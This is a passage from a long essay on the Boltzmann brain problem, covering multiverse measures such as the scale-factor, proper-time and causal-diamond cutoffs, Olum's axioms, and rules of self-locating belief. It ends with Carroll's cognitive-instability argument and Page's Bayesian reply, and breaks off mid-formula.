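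### What every vacuum would have to do

From models like these, De Simone and colleagues derive a general condition. In every vacuum where Boltzmann brains can form, they must form more slowly than the vacuum decays:

κ_BB ≪ κ_decay

Our vacuum could easily meet this condition. At Carroll's estimated brain-formation rate of e^(−10^66), it would only have to decay within about e^(10^66) years. The limit was about 20 billion years in Don Page's argument about a single universe. Both calculations use the same physics for our vacuum, but the limit is looser here because young pockets keep forming elsewhere and the cutoff counts them before the old pockets have had time to fill with brains.

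But other vacua must pass too, and for them it matters what counts as a brain. De Simone and colleagues consider any device that could reproduce the thoughts of a human brain for about a second. They estimate that it needs about 10^16 bits, because a brain has about 10^14 synapses and it takes 37 bits to record which of the 10^11 neurons each one connects to. If such a device could store as much information as physics allows for its size and energy, it would form at a rate of up to e^(−10^16) in the most favorable vacua. A less efficient device, modeled on a hot gas, gives e^(−10^21), and a brain built like ours gives e^(−10^51). So the longest a vacuum can safely last could be from about e^(10^16) to e^(10^51) Hubble times, depending on which of these devices can exist there.

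String theory may have 10^500 vacua, and a single one that fails the condition could produce enough Boltzmann brains to outnumber all the ordinary observers in the multiverse. Linde and Noorbala (2010) note in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* that the condition may hold for a broad class of vacua, but that nobody knows whether it holds for the rest. They point out that if each unexplored vacuum had a 50% chance of meeting it, the chance that all of them do would be exponentially small.

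The longest-lived vacuum, D, whose identity is unknown, has to meet a harder condition. All the ordinary observers elsewhere exist because of upward jumps out of D, so brains in D must form more slowly than those jumps happen. The jump rate is roughly e^(−S), where S is the entropy of D's horizon. If S is about 10^122, as it is for our vacuum, a jump happens about once per recurrence time. Brains would form vastly more often than that in any vacuum that could support them. De Simone and colleagues conclude that D probably has to produce no brains, perhaps because its particles can't form complex structures.

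### The youngness problem

An older and simpler cutoff uses proper time, the time measured by a clock moving with the dust. You count everything that happens before the clocks reach some reading, and then let that reading grow. Young pockets always greatly outnumber old ones in this count, so Boltzmann brains in old, empty pockets contribute very little, but the cutoff favors young pockets far too strongly.

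The fastest-inflating vacuum sets the growth rate of the whole multiverse, and its Hubble time may be close to the Planck time of about 10^(−43) seconds. If so, volume grows by a factor of about e^3 every Planck time. Pockets that are 13 billion years old when the count stops formed 0.7 billion years, or about 4 × 10^59 Planck times, later than pockets that are 13.7 billion years old, so the younger pockets are about e^(10^60) times as numerous. A pocket might contain somewhat fewer observers at 13 billion years than at 13.7, but that difference is negligible compared with a factor this large. Even observers in pockets one minute younger than ours outnumber us by a factor of about e^(10^45).

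This is the youngness problem. Bousso and colleagues found that typical observers would be "Boltzmann babies", Boltzmann brains that fluctuate into existence in the hot, dense universe just after a big bang instead of very late. A typical observer would also see background radiation much hotter than the 2.7 kelvin that astronomers measure. Bousso and colleagues tried several changes to the proper-time cutoff, but none agreed with the observed temperature. *Cosmological selection of a small weak scale from large vacuum energy*, a 2024 paper, also treats the cutoff as ruled out by observation.

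The scale-factor cutoff avoids this because every region grows at the same rate when you measure time by expansion. A fast-inflating region gains nothing by being fast. Linde and Noorbala place both cutoffs in a larger family, in which the volume of a region grows by

e^(3H^β Δt)

during a short time Δt. Setting β = 1 gives proper time and β = 0 gives scale-factor time. For any β above zero, observers are overwhelmingly too young. For any β below zero, they live mostly in cold, empty space, which is the Boltzmann brain problem. So only a value of exactly zero works. Linde and Noorbala suggest that an optimist could see this as a sign that zero is special, and a pessimist as a sign that predictions this unstable can't be physical. The optimist has a point, since zero is the only value at which expansion counts equally everywhere. But that is an argument from simplicity, and the proper-time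 cutoff is simple too.

### How the other measures compare

Andrei Linde devised the stationary measure to fix the proper-time cutoff. Different processes reach steady growth at different times, so the measure starts timing each process when its own steady growth begins. This removes the head start that caused the youngness problem.

The causal-patch and causal-diamond measures follow one observer's path through spacetime instead of using a global clock, and count only events that could be in contact with that path. Bousso's reason for this was horizon complementarity, which Dyson and colleagues also applied to de Sitter space. The results depend on where the path starts. According to Linde and Noorbala, the causal-diamond measure has a severe Boltzmann brain problem if the start follows the Hartle–Hawking proposal, a theory of how the universe began.

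| Measure | What it counts | Boltzmann brains | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-factor cutoff | Everything before space has expanded by a set factor | Outnumbered if every vacuum decays fast enough and the longest-lived one makes practically none | A slight change in the definition of time reverses the result |
| Proper-time cutoff | Everything before a set clock reading | Late ones are outnumbered, but Boltzmann babies dominate | Youngness problem; predicts radiation far hotter than we see |
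| Stationary | Each process from the start of its own steady growth | Outnumbered | Favors extreme values for the strength of gravity and the unevenness of the early universe |
| Pocket-based | Types of pocket first, then observers within a sample of one pocket | Dominate | The same extreme values; hard to define when pockets collide |
| Comoving | Each part of the initial space equally, with no extra weight for expansion | Outnumbered | Depends on how the multiverse began |
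| Causal-patch and causal-diamond | Events that could be in contact with one observer's path | Outnumbered if vacua decay fast enough and the start is suitable | Depends on how the multiverse began; some paths have infinite patches |

Freivogel describes three further relatives of the causal-diamond measure. The apparent-horizon measure uses a slightly different boundary, and the fat-geodesic measure counts only what happens within a fixed small volume around the path. The third, the "census taker" cutoff, uses the infinite patches. It follows an observer who enters a bubble with no dark energy and lives forever, and it counts everyone who could send that observer a signal. Whether it includes us depends on the tension of the wall between our vacuum and the bubble, because a wall under high tension accelerates away from us and our signals never reach it. Freivogel finds it absurd that this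 detail should decide whether we count, but he adds that, as far as anyone knows, observation does not rule the measure out.

Linde and Noorbala also tested four measures on universes where inflation ends. In their model, space has an equal chance of evolving in either of two directions, and inflation lasts longer in one of them. They compared a version where inflation is eternal with one where it isn't. Under the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs, the predictions jumped sharply between the two versions. Under the stationary measure they changed smoothly, and under the causal-diamond measure the change was smooth only if inflation lasted long enough. Linde and Noorbala say a jump doesn't necessarily count against a measure. But because of the jump, you can't check the scale-factor cutoff by trying it on a universe that is merely very large.

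### Page's variant

*Return of the Boltzmann Brains* (Page, 2006) gives a simple measure under which Boltzmann brains dominate, so they don't require a contrived one, as the table might suggest. Linde had just described a multiverse in which a fast-expanding vacuum keeps producing regions of slowly expanding vacuum like ours. At any late time in that multiverse, most of the vacuum like ours is young, so ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains.

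Page compares this to a population of imaginary humans. Each spends a youth of 100 years making frequent, orderly observations, then trillions of years of senility making occasional, confused ones. Over a lifetime, most observations are confused. But if the population grows fast enough, most humans alive at any given time are young, and most observations made at that time are orderly.

The choice of measure can change which observers dominate. Suppose that every new pocket contains one ordinary observer in its first period and one Boltzmann brain in each period afterward, forever, and that ten times as many pockets form in each period as in the one before. If you count everyone who has lived up to some late period, you find one brain for every nine ordinary observers. If you instead count everyone who ever lives in a single pocket, you find one ordinary observer and infinitely many brains,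 whichever pocket you choose.

Page prefers the second method. He writes that it would be "simpler and more natural" to count all the observations each human makes, whenever they occur. In cosmology this means counting the observers in one connected region of our vacuum, from its formation to its decay. The brains then dominate unless the region decays within about 20 billion years. Page admits that our orderly observations are strong evidence against this proposal and that Linde's does better. He offers it to show that the choice between them is ambiguous, and he is right about that, because the two methods give opposite answers about which observers are typical in the same multiverse.

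### Olum's axioms

A principle that narrows the choice of measure may be hard to find. In *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, Olum (2012) proposes two axioms that any sensible measure should obey, then describes an infinite universe in which no measure can obey both.

Under the first axiom, your probabilities should stay the same between two moments if you learn nothing new and nobody's life begins or ends in that time. Under the second, two indistinguishable observers who are together should agree on the chance of anything they can both observe.

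Suppose a machine creates three people every hour, forever. Of each three, one has a blue card in their pocket and two have red cards, but none of them has looked. They wake up in the same apartment and can talk to each other. All three are in the same position and exactly one has a blue card, so each must assign a probability of 1/3 to having it.

The machine then shuts the bedroom doors and silently rearranges the rooms into pairs, as everyone knew it would. It pairs one red-card holder from batch 1 with the blue-card holder from the same batch, and the other with the blue-card holder from batch 2. The two red-card holders from batch 2 go with the blue-card holders from batches 3 and 4, and so on. Time runs slowly in some of the rooms, so that both people in a pair have waited equally long by their own clocks. Nobody is left over, although every batch has twice as many red cards as blue.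 When the doors open again, each person faces one other, and exactly one of the two has a blue card. The second axiom now requires the probability of having a blue card to be 1/2, but the first requires it to still be 1/3, because nobody has learned anything.

This is the reordered list again, but now the people in the list notice the change. A cutoff in external time gives them a probability of 1/3 before the doors open and 1/2 afterward, because it excludes anyone whose partner does not exist yet. You could explain this change by treating the cutoff as a real end of time, since people would then learn when the doors open that the world hasn't ended. Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin instead reject the first axiom.

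Olum replies to them with a thought experiment in which exactly one of the two doors to your house is unlocked. At noon your measure gives a 99% probability that it is the front door, but you know that ten seconds later, without any new information, you will be 99% sure that it is the back door. One second after noon a tiger appears, and either door is a ten-second run away. Olum thinks neither choice makes sense, because if you run to the front door, you will be nearly certain when you arrive that it is locked, and if you run to the back door, you are running toward a door that you now believe is locked.

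Pocket-based measures can satisfy both axioms in simple cases, because they never cut a life in two. But they also count observers throughout a pocket's endless future, which is why Boltzmann brains dominate under them. A cutoff excludes the brains by ending the count at some point in each pocket's history, and that point falls in the middle of some people's lives. Olum's machine is artificial, but he shows that it works just as well if the number of people grows exponentially, as it does in eternal inflation. He doesn't establish which axiom is wrong, but he does show that the most popular way of avoiding Boltzmann brains requires either a strange view of probability or a universe that really ends.

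### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work applies an existing measure. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) adopts the scale-factor cutoff, and *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026) uses the causal-diamond measure to estimate how much ordinary matter, and therefore how many observers, a patch contains. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026) tests a conjectured limit on how long inflation can last, using both the scale-factor cutoff and a cutoff based on the volume of space that has finished inflating. If inflation is eternal, both cutoffs imply that nearly all of space violates the limit. If it isn't, some models pass the test under the scale-factor cutoff, but none pass under the volume-based one.

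A more ambitious proposal does not count observers by volume. In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, Nomura and Ugajin (2026) start from a single quantum state for a closed universe, which is finite in size but has no edge. To predict the result of an experiment, they take the part of the state that matches what the observer already knows and compare the weights it gives to the possible results. Fast-inflating regions get no advantage from their size, so there is no youngness problem. *Nonperturbative Quantum Gravity in a Closed Lorentzian Universe* (2025) set out an earlier version of the proposal.

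Boltzmann brains are still a problem in this framework, because a universe is about e^(10^120) times more likely to begin directly in our present vacuum, already empty, than in the high-energy state that leads to a big bang. If brains fluctuate into existence in that empty space, they overwhelmingly dominate. Nomura and Ugajin therefore have to assume that no brains form there, which is the position Boddy, Carroll and Pollack defended. This brings the measure problem back to the earlier dispute about whether anything happens in a stationary state.

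Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, tries to remove the brains by changing the description of the universe. In one description, space expands while particle masses stay fixed. In the other, space stays the same size while masses grow. A brain then becomes heavier over time, and because the chance of a fluctuation falls exponentially with its mass, ordinary observers dominate. Shimon concludes that the second description is preferred, but also says that no observation can tell the two apart. The number of brains that form can't depend on the units used to measure mass. It depends on the ratio of a brain's mass to the temperature, which must be the same in both descriptions if they are truly equivalent. The disagreement between the two counts therefore looks like an error in one of them rather than a reason to prefer one description.

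### Evidence or a wanted answer?

Shimon chose a description because it has few Boltzmann brains, and other physicists have chosen measures partly for the same reason. *Cosmological selection of a small weak scale from large vacuum energy* adopts the stationary measure because it avoids both the youngness problem and Boltzmann brains. The original pocket-based measure turned out to predict that we are Boltzmann brains, so its supporters refined it in a way that Bousso and colleagues say "seems ad hoc". Page's *Cosmological Measures without Volume Weighting* (2008) proposes averaging over the volume of space instead of summing over it, so that a larger universe gets no extra weight. Page calls his own idea somewhat ad hoc and most of the others ad hoc too.

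Bousso and colleagues defend the practice. They say a measure, like any other theory, should be simple, general, well defined and consistent with observation, and they recommend eliminating measures that fail these tests. Page gives a reason why this is legitimate. In a large universe the same observation can occur in many places, and the quantum state alone doesn't determine how likely you are to make it. The measure is therefore a separate part of the theory, and you can test it along with the rest.

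Bayes's rule supports them up to a point. If you give equal credence to two measures, one under which nearly all observations are orderly and one under which only one in a billion is, an orderly observation reduces your credence in the second to about one in a billion. This reasoning isn't circular. De Simone and colleagues argue similarly that an observer who shares all her memories with countless brains should expect her next observation to be incoherent, but it is coherent.

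The argument has two weaknesses. Like Feynman's, it works only if the observer can trust that the earlier observations happened. The same update also raises her credence in every measure that predicts orderly observations, including any built for that purpose, so it can rule out some measures but can't determine which of the remaining ones is right. She also can't use a remaining measure as independent evidence that Boltzmann brains are rare, because she kept it for making them rare.

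*Realism about the external world* notes that the tool, if it worked, could rule out a cosmological model that agrees with every observation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* denies that it works. It argues that an observer with no built-in preference for orderly explanations would conclude that it is probably a Boltzmann brain even in a universe that contains none, so the problem lies in the observer's prior and not in the model or the measure.

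One useful test that doesn't involve Boltzmann brains is whether a measure makes our value of the cosmological constant typical among those observers see. In 2007 Bousso and colleagues thought the causal-diamond measure did this better than any rival. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) reports less clear-cut results. If equal amounts of matter get equal weight, the typical observed value is well above ours, but under the causal-patch and causal-diamond measures it is always below ours. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that most approaches to the measure problem lead to similar conclusions, but in its models every pocket ends up in the same vacuum, which makes the problem milder.

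The other way to settle the matter would be to derive the measure from a theory of quantum gravity. Freivogel notes that string theory has exact descriptions of some universes with a negative or zero cosmological constant. When he wrote, it had no exact description of an eternally inflating universe with a positive cosmological constant. The proposals of 2026 still have to assume the properties of quantum gravity that would keep Boltzmann brains from dominating.

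## If Boltzmann brains dominate, should you think you are one?

Suppose physicists established that we live in universe B, with about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains and no more than 10^124 ordinary observers. To get from those counts to a credence about yourself, you need a rule for self-locating belief. Under the most natural rule, you should be almost certain that you are a Boltzmann brain. Philosophers have found several ways to avoid that conclusion, but each has a drawback. Some preserve only your belief that you are not a lone brain in empty space, and leave open the possibility that your whole planet is a fluctuation.

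### From counts to credences

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The chance of picking an ordinary observer is nearly 1 in universe A and about e^(−10^122) in universe B. If you start with equal credence in the two universes and take it as given that you are ordinary, then by Bayes's rule you should be practically certain that you live in A. Carroll calls this the standard argument against cosmologies full of Boltzmann brains.

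Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you from all possible observers, so a universe gets more prior weight the more observers it contains. Write O for the number of ordinary observers, which is the same in both universes, and N for the total number of observers. Multiplying the extra weight by the chance of being ordinary gives

N × (O / N) = O

for A and B alike. The penalty on B cancels, and your credences stay equal.

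This works only if you know that you are ordinary. Carroll doesn't go further, but if all you know is what you seem to experience, self-indication weights each universe by the number of observers who have that experience. Universe A might contain one such observer. Using De Simone and colleagues' figure of 10^16 bits for a brain, perhaps one Boltzmann brain in 2^(10^16) matches you exactly, so B would still contain about e^(10^122) matching brains. You should then be practically certain that you are a Boltzmann brain in B.

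The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to self-indication for a different reason. Suppose two theories fit every observation equally well and predict no Boltzmann brains, but one predicts a trillion times as many people as the other. Self-indication makes the theory with more people a trillion times as probable as the other before anyone has tested either. Bostrom called this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher.

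The indifference principle is weaker because it compares only observers who share your evidence and live in the same world. Builes (2024), in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, introduces it with two indistinguishable rooms, each containing a perfect duplicate of the same person. Neither duplicate has reason to favor one room, so each should have a credence of 1/2 that they are in the first. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, describes a world with 1,000 observers whose experience is exactly like yours, 999 of them Boltzmann brains. If you live there, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be 0.999. The principle doesn't settle whether you live in A or B. But if your credence in B is one half, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should also be about one half.

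Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects both self-sampling and self-indication as ad hoc because they require an arbitrary decision about who counts as an observer. Under Neal's rule, you take into account everything you seem to know, including every detail of your memories, but nothing about your place in the universe. You then ask how probable it is, under each theory, that someone has exactly those data. Carroll adds that if several observers have the same data, you should divide your credence equally among them, which brings back the indifference principle.

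Neal's rule favors universe B over universe A, because Boltzmann brains with your exact data are practically certain to exist in B, whereas A contains someone with your data only if its history happened to produce you. With Carroll's addition, the rule implies that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

| Rule | A or B, starting from equal credences | Are you a brain if you live in B? |
|---|---|---|
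| Self-sampling, if you know you are ordinary | Almost certainly A | No, by assumption |
| Self-sampling with self-indication, if you know you are ordinary | Still equal | No, by assumption |
| Self-sampling with self-indication, if you know only your experience | Almost certainly B | Almost certainly |
| Indifference principle | No answer | Almost certainly |
| Neal's rule with Carroll's addition | B | Almost certainly |

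### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, deny that you should treat yourself as a random pick. They imagine two theories, one in which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, and another in which Jupiter is uninhabited.

Carroll's version gives Jovian life a probability of 0.5 and assumes 10^12 Jovians if there are any. Hartle and Srednicki put the number of humans at 6.57 × 10^9, which would be about 0.65% of all the intelligent beings in the solar system. Under self-sampling, the probability that you are human is therefore 0.0065 if the Jovians exist and 1 if they don't. Your credence in Jovians falls from 0.5 to

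0.0065 / (0.0065 + 1) ≈ 0.0065

You would be more than 99% sure that Jupiter is uninhabited without having looked.

Hartle and Srednicki call this mistake the selection fallacy. The calculation would be right if someone had picked one being at random from the whole solar system and told you the result, but nobody did. Beings on Earth notice that they exist and call themselves humans, whatever is happening on Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki add that they are both human, which clearly would not justify squaring the factor of 0.0065.

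They would instead judge a theory by the probability that our data occur at least once, anywhere. They model this with a universe that passes through many cycles, each red or blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, all of them red under one theory and only 100 of them red under another, and you see that your cycle is red. If the chance that a cycle contains an observer is one in a million, the probability that anyone sees red is about 0.001 under the first theory and 0.0001 under the second, so your observation favors the first by ten to one. If that chance is one in ten, both probabilities are above 0.9999, and your observation favors neither theory.

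In a large enough universe, then, almost no observation would count against a theory. Bousso and colleagues objected that this would end experimental science. An unlikely result is bound to turn up somewhere if enough laboratories run the experiment, so you could not reject any theory until you knew how many other laboratories there were. Building a second laboratory would even make the results from the first less conclusive. The objection is serious because scientists do learn from experiments without first counting the laboratories in the universe.

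### A separate assumption about who we are

In *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010), Hartle and Srednicki divide a cosmological theory into a physical model, which determines how many observers of each kind exist, and a xerographic distribution, which gives the probability that we are any particular one of them. Physicists can test the two together.

One option is a uniform distribution over all observers, which gives the same result as self-sampling. Another gives each ordinary observer a probability of 1/O and each Boltzmann brain zero. Universe B predicts our orderly observations very badly under the uniform distribution, but as well as A does under the second. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) presents this as an advantage, because a physicist can drop the assumption that we are typical and keep the theory.

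Carroll thinks excluding the brains "seems like cheating". The distribution that excludes them sorts observers by whether their memories are accurate, which they cannot check, rather than by the data they have, as Neal's rule does. In a long-lived universe, some fluctuated observers would have good evidence for a low-entropy past until the background radiation suddenly disappeared from their telescopes. Carroll asks what entitles us to assume in advance that we are not among them.

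The complaint is fair but not decisive, because most answers to ordinary skepticism also begin with some trust in the senses that no observation could justify. The problem with the second distribution is that the only reason to accept it is that it leads to the conclusion it was chosen to support.

### Identical programs

De Simone and colleagues defend equal weights in the first footnote of their paper on the scale-factor cutoff. They treat the brain as a sophisticated computer, so an ordinary observer and the Boltzmann brains who share her memories are computers running the same program with the same data. These computers behave identically until they receive different input, and the program cannot determine which of them it is running on. De Simone and colleagues conclude that any intelligent prediction the program makes must treat all the computers as equally likely.

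This is an idealization for a human brain, but it applies directly to software agents. An operator can start the same saved program with the same data on a thousand machines, and a fluctuation could in principle produce one more machine in that state.

The footnote doesn't explain why a program that cannot tell its copies apart should treat them as equally likely. Identical programs must give identical answers, but that doesn't determine which answer is right. Take Pittard's 1,000 duplicates, and let p be the credence each one has that it is a brain. If you score every copy by its squared error, the average is

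0.999 (1 − p)² + 0.001 p²

which is lowest at p = 0.999. If you score only the ordinary copy, the error is lowest at p = 0. So equal weights are best for a program that should be accurate on average across all its copies. Someone who cares only about the ordinary copy has a reason to choose other weights.

### Evidence from outside the head

The indifference principle covers only observers who share your evidence, so you can avoid its conclusion if Boltzmann brains don't share yours. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that evidence includes facts about your surroundings as well as how things seem to you. On this view, when you look at your hands, your evidence includes the fact that you have hands, and a brain in empty space with the same experience lacks that evidence.

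Builes points out that this view protects you only against small fluctuations. Whole planets and galaxies can fluctuate into existence too, and a person on a Boltzmann planet has hands. You could be sure that you are sitting on a chair and still not know whether your planet and everything on it came from a fluctuation.

Saad's *Lessons from the Void* applies a similar idea to consciousness. On one theory Saad considers, a brain has an experience of a blue triangle only if its state tracks blue triangles, meaning that the state would vary with them under the right conditions. A lone Boltzmann brain's states don't track anything, so on this theory it has no experiences, and since you do have experiences, you are not one.

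Saad then raises the problem of larger fluctuations, under the heading "Boltzmannian Revenge". A fluctuation could produce a long-lasting region whose creatures have working bodies and perceive their surroundings. A region extending only two meters from a brain may be too small for tracking, but one that spans a planet and lasts millions of years could contain creatures who evolved there and whose everyday beliefs are true. Their astronomy would still be wrong, because the light reaching their telescopes would not come from the stars they think they see. In a universe like B, such creatures would vastly outnumber the descendants of the big bang.

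To exclude them too, Saad suggests that whether a creature is conscious might depend on the physical state of the entire universe. The law connecting matter to experience would assign experiences in whatever fairly simple way gives conscious beings the most knowledge. Creatures in regions too small for good astronomy would then have no experiences at all. Saad concedes that this requires fine-tuning, since most conceivable laws of this kind would not protect cosmology. Some of the physical solutions also need fine-tuning, but physicists can at least look for vacuum decay or changing dark energy, whereas nobody knows how to test for a law like Saad's.

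### A Bayesian reply

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, accept that the brains are conscious and share your evidence, but deny that you should think you are one. They write Bayes's rule as a ratio, with E for your total evidence:

P(brain | E) / P(ordinary | E) = [P(brain) / P(ordinary)] × [P(E | brain) / P(E | ordinary)]

Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that, before you learned any cosmology, you were right to be confident that you are an ordinary observer. If the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain started at 1 to 100, your evidence would have to be 100 times as probable for a brain as for an ordinary observer to make the odds even. They argue that it is less probable for a brain. An ordinary observer's experiences have to be reasonably coherent, while a brain could experience any jumble of sensations, so any one coherent experience makes up a smaller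 share of what a brain could experience. Your evidence can therefore strongly support the theory that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains without supporting the claim that you are one.

This can be true even though living in such a universe makes it more likely that you are a brain. One fact can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. Dogramaci and Schoenfield illustrate this with a roulette wheel. Learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 would make 3 or 4 more likely. But learning that it landed on 1 or 2 rules out 3 and 4.

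The reply works only if the indifference principle is false, because under that principle anyone confident of living in B must be just as confident of being a brain. Dogramaci and Schoenfield therefore try to show that the principle has absurd consequences. Suppose you are an ordinary observer with reliable senses, and you have excellent evidence that most observers who share your evidence are brains. Dogramaci and Schoenfield derive from the principle that your credence in this hypothesis must still be below one half.

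The derivation further assumes that the hypothesis would also have a probability below one half if you were a brain. This assumption fails if the only options are universes A and B, because A contains practically no brains, so any brain is almost certainly in B. Pittard argues that the case against indifference rests on "subtle confusions". Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues withdraw most of that case in a 2026 draft, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*. They concede that two of the original arguments have questionable assumptions and that the remaining one derives only the kind of skeptical consequence they already expected. The Bayesian reply now needs another reason to reject indifference.

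It also covers less than its title suggests. Dogramaci and Schoenfield use "Boltzmann brain" only for brains that are radically deceived, and they count people in a stable fluctuated galaxy as ordinary observers. They say they are not trying to defend any claim about how our galaxy began.

### A bias against being deceived

The 2026 draft explores replacing indifference with a bias that gives each deceived observer a smaller prior probability than each undeceived observer in the same world. The ratio between the two probabilities is a fixed discount factor. The motivation is that many answers to skepticism, such as the answer that you could not inquire into anything without trusting yourself, explain why you may trust your own senses but not why everyone else may trust theirs. Under indifference, you cannot trust your own senses without also trusting other people's. For example, if engineers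 were close to keeping people's brains in vats and feeding them false experiences, an opponent of skepticism who accepted indifference might have to be very confident that the project would fail.

For Boltzmann brains, the bias would have to be enormous. The draft's examples use a discount factor of 0.1, which would make no noticeable difference in universe B. That universe contains e^(10^122) duplicates of you, so you could think you were ordinary only if the factor were below about e^(−10^122).

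A bias can also distort beliefs about chance. Suppose a person lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night, and then someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, a second person is born on Tuesday in another green room. If it lands heads, the second person is born in a white room lit with green light and mistakes it for a green room. With self-sampling and a discount factor of 0.1, the person on Monday, if she knows what day it is, should have a credence of 20/31, or about 65%, that the coin will land heads. This is because the discount gives the deceived person only a small share of the probability of heads, which leaves a larger share for the person on Monday. Combining the bias with self-indication returns her credence to 50%, but the presumptuous philosopher problem then returns, because worlds with more undeceived observers become more probable.

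It is also hard to define who is deceived. Suppose a woman knows that a wall is white and deliberately shines a red light on it. If she counts as deceived because the wall looks red, a strong enough bias against being deceived will make her confident that it is red. Dogramaci and colleagues consider counting people as deceived when their rational beliefs are inaccurate, but that is circular, because the bias helps determine which beliefs are rational.

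### Keeping indifference

Builes defends the indifference principle. If you and a duplicate are in different places in the same world, the theory that you are in the first place is no simpler than the theory that you are in the second, because both places are occupied either way. Favoring one place also leads to a strange disagreement. Suppose one of you will soon be tortured, and you think you are probably safe. Your duplicate has the same evidence and reasons the same way, and so thinks that you are probably the one who will be tortured.

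Builes accepts that the principle threatens to lead to skepticism about the whole external world, but only given eternalism, the view that past, present and future things all exist. An eternalist who learns that the future contains countless brains with her experiences has to count them among the observers she might be. A presentist, who believes that only present things exist, can ignore future brains just as she can ignore the brains in a merely possible universe.

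If Builes is right, the number on a door can be evidence about the nature of time. Suppose that of three duplicates, one exists at an earlier time, in a room labeled 1, and two exist at a later time, in rooms labeled 1 and 2. An eternalist duplicate should give a probability of 1/3 to being in the room labeled 2. A presentist who thinks the two times equally likely should give it 1/4. A duplicate who steps outside and sees a 2 therefore gains some evidence for eternalism. Builes accepts this result, but it may make others doubt that the principle should depend on what exists.

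Presentism also lets you ignore only the brains that don't exist yet. That is enough in universe B, where nearly all of them form in the far future. But in eternal inflation, old pockets where brains are already forming can exist at the same time as our young one, so a presentist would have to count those brains too.

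## Does Carroll's argument from cognitive instability succeed?

Carroll's argument succeeds in part. It shows that you can't both trust the astronomical evidence for a theory with domination and conclude from it that you are a Boltzmann brain. It doesn't show that such a theory is false, and it only weakly supports Carroll's proposed remedy of giving every such theory a prior of zero or nearly zero. Ordinary Bayesian updating can achieve much of what the remedy is meant to achieve, but only under disputed assumptions about self-locating belief.

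### Looking at the sky again

The standard argument against a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains is that I would almost certainly be one in such a universe, and I am not one. Carroll rejects this argument. He uses a dialogue between a worried scientist, W, and a calmer one, S, to show that nobody has evidence that they are not a Boltzmann brain.

S points out that she has arms and legs and that her surroundings are far from equilibrium. W replies that this excludes only the smallest fluctuations, and that nearly all observers with arms, legs and an office are in the smallest fluctuation that contains those things. S then appeals to the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the big bang, as evidence that entropy was much lower billions of years ago. W answers that a telescope detects only the photons that enter it, and in a fluctuating universe those photons are far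 more likely to have formed nearby by chance than to have come from a big bang.

S now tries Feynman's test. If the radiation was a chance arrangement, it should be gone a moment later, so she waits a second, looks again and finds it still there. But W points out that S now has only a memory of looking twice, and that almost all observers with this memory are fluctuations too. Looking a thousand more times would not help, so even an ordinary observer, who would see the radiation every time, could never use it to prove that she was ordinary.

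### From the theory to doubt about the theory

Carroll therefore relies on a different argument, and credits the philosopher David Albert with the idea of cognitive instability. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. What you seem to know about physics and astronomy supports a theory with domination.
2. If that theory is true, you are almost certainly a fluctuation, even given everything you seem to see and remember.
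3. A fluctuation's apparent knowledge, including its knowledge of physics, has no reliable connection to the world outside it.
4. So if you believe the theory, you should also believe that you have no good reason to believe it.
5. It is unreasonable to believe something while believing that you have no good reason to.

So nobody can reasonably believe the theory on the basis of that evidence. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, compares such a believer to someone who is sure the time is 8:17 because a clock shows 8:17, even after learning that the clock displays times at random. Giving up the belief doesn't seem to help. If you decide you are not a Boltzmann brain, you can trust your memories again, so the astronomical evidence again supports domination and the same problem returns.

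Carroll writes that theories of this kind "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", but the problem in the five steps arises when someone believes the theory, whether or not it is true. Step 2 also depends on the indifference principle, or something close to it.

Carroll concedes that a cognitively unstable theory might be true and that no evidence could noticeably lower our credence in it. He would set its prior to zero, or very close to zero, because he thinks it unreasonable to give much credence to a theory under which we would have no right to give much credence to anything. He applies this to the whole cosmological model, not just to the possibility that we are fluctuations. If a model such as ΛCDM turns out to imply that Boltzmann brains dominate, he thinks cosmologists should modify it or look for a better one.

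The argument and the remedy involve three different claims:

- **The belief is unstable.** Holding it removes your grounds for holding it.
- **The theory is improbable.** Your credence in it should be low once you have weighed the evidence.
- **The theory should be excluded beforehand.** Its prior should be so low that no evidence you could get would make it credible.

An improbable theory does not necessarily undermine the reasons for believing it, and a theory that does undermine them is not necessarily improbable. The theory that the Earth is flat is improbable, but you could believe it without undermining your own reasons. If a conspiracy controlled all your evidence about it, you could not believe in it on good evidence, but it might still be fairly likely.

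### Why an orderly experience counts against domination

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) agrees that theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate are cognitively unstable, but sees no need for a special rule against them. Dogramaci and Schoenfield argued that any given coherent experience is less probable for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer, and Page uses the same point against theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate. If nearly all observers were Boltzmann brains, your orderly experience would be very improbable, so having it favors a theory without them.

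Suppose there are N_O possible orderly experiences and N_D disordered ones. In both theories, ordinary observers have each orderly experience n times. In the theory with domination, Boltzmann brains also have every possible experience, orderly or not, p times. If E is your present, orderly experience, then

P(E | no brains) = 1 / N_O

P(E | domination) = (n + p) / [(n + p) N_O + p N_D]

and the first probability is larger than the second by a factor of

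1 + p N_D / [(n + p) N_O]

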